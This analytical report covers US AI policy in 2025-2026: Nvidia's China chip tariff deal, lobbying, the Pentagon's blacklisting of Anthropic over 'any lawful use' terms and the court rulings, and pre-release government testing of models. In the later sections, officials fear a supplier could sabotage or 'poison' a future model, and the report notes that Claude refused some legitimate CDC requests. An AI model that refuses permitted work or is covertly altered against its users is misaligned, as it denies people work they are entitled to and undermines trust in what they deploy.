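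The administration can reply that the tariff might also apply to some chips used domestically, and that it would not apply to chips a company made in the United States and sold to China, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees. But Huang's testimony doesn't help the government, because he described the 25% as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

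The tariff also needs its own legal basis. Trump used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted import licence fees under this law in 1976. In February 2026, it ruled that a different emergency law does not authorise duties, and noted that Section 232 does. The legal difficulty is that the Commerce Department found the country too dependent on foreign chips, but the tariff exempts nearly all chips meant for American use. It falls mainly on chips that would never have entered the country without the testing rule.

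Finally, the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The 2025 deal had a decent defence because many of the chips were exported from Taiwan and never from a US state, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* Bringing the H200 through the United States gave the government a convenient place to collect its money but weakened this defence. The government could try to call the payment a charge for services, which courts sometimes allow, but such a charge should match the cost of the service, and 25% of a chip's value has little to do with the cost of testing it.

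A court could settle all this only if someone sued. Nvidia has little reason to, because if it won, the government could refuse its licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court for company records in January 2026, but they did not ask the judge to end the arrangement. Dong argues that many others could sue, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors get more computing power under the deal. The Congressional Research Service is less sure who would have the right to sue. It adds that if nobody with that right does, Congress's response may decide whether the arrangement survives.

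This is close to what Davidoff and Zaring described. The president negotiated the price himself, lawyers then fitted it into existing statutes, and the company paying does not want to complain. Even Nvidia's limits are commercial, since a fee is easier to bear when competitors pay it too. BigGo Finance reported that Huang said the company would comply with such a demand if the government followed proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

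Trump said in December 2025 that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already hinted at more such deals (Reason, 2025). The Tax Policy Center warned that the government might favour its business partners over their competitors, and that companies might use political influence to win exceptions.

### Where the deal stands now

The deal has produced far fewer sales than either side hoped. An export official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Sales were still tiny in the summer, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, counting all licensed chips of the H200's generation. The government's 25% tariff would raise about $600 million if it applied to the full sale price of all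 those chips.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, who was briefly standing in for Huang, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason. Beijing had been limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending its approval.

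Washington had been much more willing to approve chip sales. House investigators revealed on 19 November that the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Counting other Nvidia and AMD chips, the department licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

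BigGo Finance reported that the administration tightened export controls from mid-November, including on data centres in third countries that Chinese companies use remotely. But in early December Trump said he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. If it did, the government would profit as a shareholder from the exports it regulates.

### Nvidia and Anthropic on opposite sides

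Huang has long argued that export controls shut American companies out of a large market and encourage China to develop its own chips (Fortune, 2025). Some independent analysts partly agree. *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* suggests that selling more to China could make American AI technology the global standard, though China would still plan to replace that technology.

They also disagree about whether Chinese orders leave fewer chips for American buyers. Dong says they may, since the H200 competes with Nvidia's newer chips for the same factory capacity. CSIS's *Export Controls* finds that making H200s does not meaningfully reduce the supply of the newest line, Vera Rubin, because the two have separate supply chains.

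Nvidia's Huang lobbied for months before the January change in licensing, AsiaOne reported. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a nearly $10.5 million campaign through the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

Anthropic lobbied for the opposite result. On 2 December 2025, its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, urged a Senate subcommittee to keep chips like the H200 out of China. Two days later, the subcommittee's chairman, Pete Ricketts, and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced a bill that would keep the existing limits in place for 30 months. These details come from *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a Chinese article hostile to Anthropic that presents the company as the centre of a five-year campaign against Nvidia.

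The dispute split the industry openly in September 2026. Three bills had reached the Senate's annual defence package. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licences for sensitive chips before they took effect, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked lawmakers to remove all three. Anthropic supported the bills and quit the association (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*).

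Each company's argument about the national interest also suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use them. But OpenAI and Google also compete with those developers, and they stayed in an association that fought the bills. Their membership doesn't prove that either agreed with everything in the letter, and both may have other reasons to stay on good terms with Nvidia, a major supplier to AI developers. Still, self-interest alone doesn't reliably predict which side an AI company will take.

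### How much influence the companies have

Early research on this question relied mostly on insiders' observations. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies would secure weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials discuss), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten thought companies exerted influence through academic research.

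That study describes how a small group of informed people saw influence before Trump returned to office. It could not show whether companies had changed any particular decision, and it came before the government began taking a share of chip sales.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog group POGO. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. Some of the money is Anthropic's and pays for lobbying in favour of chip controls, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, went too far when he told POGO that all of it is against regulation.

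The record on chips is mixed, and spending figures don't show who won. Congress dropped an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defence package after Nvidia and the White House opposed it, according to Sleepy. In 2026 the three newer bills passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with support from both parties, and the White House gave technical help on them before they entered the Senate package. They had not become law by 4 December, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) quoted two Republican chairmen urging Congress to pass export controls before the end of the year.

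## Defence contracts and the "any lawful use" clause

Nvidia had to bargain with the US government because no other government could license its exports. The government also has leverage when it buys AI models, because it can choose among several sellers. In 2026 the Pentagon used that leverage to make suppliers give up their own limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's response.

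### The contracts of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon did not commit to spending the full amount. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ruling, by Judge Rita Lin, also gives a detailed history of the dispute.

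The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the civilian government, arranged for agencies to get chatbots for almost nothing. Google charged 47 cents per agency and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months, undercutting the $1 offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies presumably hoped that officials who got used to a chatbot would keep it when the price went up. But the low prices also let agencies try several chatbots and drop one without losing much.

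Anthropic started with an advantage in classified work. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's rules for these customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Both prohibitions existed only in writing. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

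### Why one supplier's refusal carries little weight

Suppose Anthropic's model is worth 100 a year to the Pentagon with the two limits in place, and a rival's slightly weaker model is worth 95 with the same limits. Removing the limits from either model adds 10. If both companies insist on the limits, the Pentagon accepts them and buys from Anthropic. If only the rival drops the limits, its offer is worth 105 against Anthropic's 100, and it wins the contract with a weaker model.

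Anthropic could keep its limits only if its model were worth over 10 more than the rival's. It could also compete on price, but a company that charges an agency $1 can barely lower its price. The rival wins the contract only by dropping its own limits, and the same incentive drives the race over safety.

The buyer can strengthen its position further by announcing that it will make no exceptions. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth did this on 9 January 2026, when he told officials in a strategy memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy prohibits it.

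### From negotiation to ultimatum

The argument had begun in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

From December, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who now also sits on a White House AI task force. Amodei wanted to prohibit the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare because he did not think it was reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also wanted a prohibition on surveillance because it was concerned that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" and that existing law had not been written for it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

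The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the role Anthropic's technology played. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had made officials doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to its technology being used in the operation.

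Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

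Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation in a post that said no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

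The paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk assessment 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

### What the other companies accepted

xAI had reportedly agreed to the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the evening of 27 February, within hours of Trump's order.

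OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement protected the same principles on surveillance and weapons that Anthropic had defended. OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day. After heavy criticism, it announced stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic.

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" and then lists some limits. They compare with Anthropic's as follows:

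| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Means of control | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own safety software, cloud-only deployment and security-cleared staff |

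The amendment brought OpenAI's position on surveillance fairly close to Anthropic's. It covers tracking Americans with personal data bought from commercial brokers, which was a serious gap in the first version because the government can often buy such data without a warrant. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. But the words "intentional" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave the Pentagon's lawyers more room for interpretation than a plain prohibition would.

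The two companies' terms differ more on weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's clause therefore forbids little that the Pentagon's own rules permit, while Anthropic's would have ruled out some lawful weapons. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so the Pentagon could not escape the limits by loosening its policy later, though this does not make the current policy any stricter.

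OpenAI relies more on technical controls. In a message to staff on 27 February, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He wrote this before the amendments and about a competitor that had just taken his customer. If the controls work as OpenAI describes, the company is better able in practice to stop a use it dislikes than Anthropic ever was. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to its clause, but treated Anthropic's possible interference as a threat to national security.

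Google signed a classified agreement in April that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information, a technology news site. Under the reported terms, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google can cite the restrictions when its employees complain, but without a veto it has little way to enforce them. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with several companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX.

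The GSA proposed extending this approach to civilian agencies in draft contract language of March 2026, which would require suppliers to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose. A developer that wanted to keep its own limits would then find it hard to avoid the clause by turning down military work.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains.

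| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Also "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Judge Lin blocks the designation, 26 March | Three judges leave it in force, 8 April |
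| Main ruling | Lin strikes it down, 27 August | Judges uphold it 2–1, 25 September |

In March Judge Lin suspended the designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. In August she made her decision final on nearly every claim.

Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained which less drastic measures he had considered. Regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity.

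The Pentagon's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could do neither, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon installs it. The installed model doesn't change until a new version completely replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers must test that version first. The government then dropped the claim about shutdowns and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. It accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only difference left between Claude and the others was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

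Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company due process by condemning it before giving it notice and a chance to reply. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none.

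The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

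Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. They held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without any bad motive, because the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted that the company meant well. But he wrote that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

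The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing to accept an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It treated the missing advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration in June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, it did not cover an honest supplier that openly enforced its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

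The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, but they did not strictly contradict each other on the statutes. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for the D.C. Circuit's answer. He issued it two days before Amodei publicly refused, and its outcome depended on whether Anthropic accepted the clause. But the press had been covering the dispute since January, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern about sabotage before the dispute became public. Michael's assessment also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for its higher risk. Most awkwardly for the government, its lawyers told Lin that the risk of a poisoned model would exist regardless of its contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the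 danger that supposedly justified the designation.

Katsas's reading of the 2018 law is hard to limit to Anthropic. Every developer shapes its models through training and could deliver one that refuses an order. If a developer's good intentions are irrelevant, the law gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude almost any AI supplier it distrusts.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it made four arguments:

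- The majority's reading of the 2018 law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress requires, and offered a single sentence about urgency as his reason.
- An American company received less protection than courts have given to alleged foreign terrorist organisations.
- The majority overlooked Hegseth's own words as evidence of retaliation, including his attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

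The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

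Neither side has announced a settlement. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems, while other agencies can still use it.

### Who should decide what the military may do

Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund or ban a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden operations, a commander might have to check several companies' policies before acting, and the companies could change those policies. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, argued that a company should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only outside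 brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be a bad arrangement during a missile attack. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Katsas took the general danger seriously and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

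An "any lawful use" clause settles what the customer is allowed to ask a model to do, but the model can still refuse or make a mistake. The Pentagon would have to test for such failures whichever supplier it used.

Anthropic's two limits, on weapons and surveillance, should also be judged separately. The weapons limit was partly a judgement about reliability, and a manufacturer often knows better than its customer what its product can't safely do. The Pentagon has good reason to hear that warning, though it can weigh it against its own tests. The surveillance limit was more political. Anthropic thought the law had fallen behind the technology, but Congress has a much better claim than a company to decide how far the government may watch its citizens. Because Congress has not updated the law for AI, however, Pentagon lawyers would mostly decide how old rules apply to AI under the "any lawful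 use" clause.

Both sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, Amodei offered to help it switch, and Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It is harder to settle what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, beyond taking its business elsewhere.

Some conservatives thought the designation went much too far. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called it "plain old bullying". Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

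The sums involved help explain that fear. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times the contract's annual value. A supplier that risks losing only a contract may accept that loss to keep its limits on how its product is used. If it could also lose customers who have nothing to do with the military, it will probably drop those limits before anyone asks. It may also keep quiet about faults in its product, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about what it buys.

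Anthropic made the estimate itself, and the worst did not happen. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, and the company's sales grew greatly. But another supplier can't count on a quick injunction, and the D.C. Circuit has since upheld one of the two designations.

### How much bargaining power each side had

Rivals' acceptance greatly weakened Anthropic's position at the Pentagon. Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI's announcement that evening made the threat credible. As the Pentagon then moved workflows off Claude, it depended less on the model and its bargaining position grew stronger.

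Anthropic's rivals were less comfortable with its punishment. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Four technology trade associations also filed in support of Anthropic, including the Information Technology Industry Council, to which both OpenAI and Google belong. This position made sense for a competitor, which could take the business Anthropic had lost and still want a court to protect its own right to refuse future demands.

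The government's position was weaker because much of it still wanted to use Claude. Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and the Pentagon needed months to remove software it had supposedly found too dangerous to use. Within weeks, officials outside the Pentagon were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to National Review, agencies were still using Claude in April under Lin's first ruling.

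This made the president's ban much less frightening and damaged the government's case in San Francisco. Lin cited the continued negotiations and the interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. The administration remained divided in September. A Pentagon official restated the ban after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks had put it in doubt (Curi, 2026).

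Claude's usefulness gave Anthropic enough power to survive the dispute, but not enough to get its terms back into a Pentagon contract. Anthropic also had unusually high revenue. At its sales rate in October 2026, $100 million was about an eighth of 1% of a year's revenue. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence work would have found it much harder to refuse Hegseth.

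## Government testing of models before release

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the government may use a model it has already bought. Officials also want to examine models before release, while developers can still fix problems. They started with a few testing agreements that left release decisions to the companies. By the end of June 2026, without any new statute, officials were choosing which organisations could use the strongest new models.

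### The testing agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was moving away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware found that CAISI's main work hardly changed and that it still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

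CAISI has since renegotiated the two original agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be classified.

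Developers keep most of the power under this arrangement because CAISI can't block a release. NIST's announcement calls any product improvements that follow testing "voluntary". It sets no deadlines and doesn't say whether a company that has signed may withhold a particular model from testing.

A British example shows how easily a developer can refuse testing. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

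### How Mythos changed the administration's view

Until spring 2026 the White House had mostly tried to remove rules on AI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made that approach harder to justify, because a model so good at finding software flaws can help attackers as much as defenders.

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, but by mid-April federal agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). An administration official said the talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Pentagon.

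Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May and that Chinese laboratories were trying to catch up. Officials could depend on Anthropic's caution while it was the only company with such a model, but once several developers had one, the least careful of them could release it to everybody.

The timing supports the view that these models caused the change in policy, because the new CAISI agreements and the first reports of an executive order came about a month after Mythos Preview. But Trump also faced growing hostility to AI within his party. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to him asking for more oversight of frontier models.

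### The order Trump declined to sign

The White House shared a draft executive order with companies late on Tuesday, 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump was due to sign it on Thursday with technology executives around him. He canceled the signing a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else.

News organisations gave several accounts of what had happened:

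- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, reportedly told him on Wednesday night that companies were already cooperating. He argued that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory.
- Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).
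- Semafor reported that the opponents found allies among the president's economic advisers and the vice president's staff. OpenAI supported the order.
- Some reports put the cancellation down to the guest list, because several chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeated this explanation from Politico and also published the full draft.

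The evidence about Sacks is fairly consistent. The claims about Musk and Zuckerberg are weaker because they come from unnamed people, and Musk and Meta dispute the timing. Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and added, "I still don't know what was in that executive order". The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation with Trump also came afterwards.

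If the reports are right, the developers did not disagree about testing itself. Musk's xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI two weeks earlier. The draft would have added a long wait and involved more agencies. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury Department should lead work on software security, which other agencies normally handle. The source also wondered whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to test it too.

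Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. Despite the fuss, he changed very little:

| | Unsigned May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who designs the review | The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The same |
| Who designates covered models | Director of the NSA | The same |
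| Commerce Department's role | Director of NIST consulted | Secretary of Commerce consulted, through the director of NIST |
| Mandatory licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |

The companies' main gain was a review period shortened by 60 days. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days in total, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, since Trump then signed practically the same document.

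### What the June order does

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build the following process:

1. **Classified benchmarks.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist with hacking. They also work out how capable a model must be for the review to cover it.
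2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. **Government access.** The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
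4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations to get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners. If those partners then have exclusive access for another month, the public waits two months. Press reports often described the review as the last step before a public launch, which makes the possible delay look shorter than it is.

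The signed order doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds a model too dangerous to release. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a day before the planned May signing that the draft would put off this question. Under the signed order, a developer could presumably hand over a model, hear that it was dangerous and release it anyway.

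The disclaimer says that nothing in this section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from using that section to create a licensing system. Another passage preserves every power agencies already have by law, including the power to control exports.

### Export controls and approved users

The Commerce Department used that power ten days later to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even those who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and that the company disabled all access to both models.

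Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the directive's legal basis was hard to judge because the government did not publish it. The reason for the directive was also unclear, and two factors could have contributed. Amazon had taken its findings about Fable 5's safeguards to the White House, and Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) cited concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos.

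On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 US institutions. He kept the right to change the restrictions and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and future releases. Anthropic had made this "voluntary" commitment while the government was keeping the company's two newest products off the market. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

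OpenAI received similar treatment at the end of June. At the government's request, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, each of which officials had to approve. Gao (2026) wrote in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI had been forced to do this. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that released a model without the government's approval.

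### Glasswing, Daybreak and Gold Eagle

Before June, the developers chose the early users of their restricted models themselves. Anthropic did so for Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could have access to frontier AI. Constantin (2026), summarising the CNBC report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the government had to approve the partner lists for both programmes. The decisions were moving to a new government programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) described the report slightly more cautiously, writing that Gold Eagle "would create" a central body with authority over access.

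The White House replied that participation was voluntary. This is true of the June order, under which developers and officials choose trusted partners together. The order also set up an AI and cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but did not give it power to choose a company's customers.

The White House's answer is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, but Lutnick's letter shows a cabinet secretary approving the users of a private company's model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a "soft compliance system" and told Yicai that companies cannot refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security.

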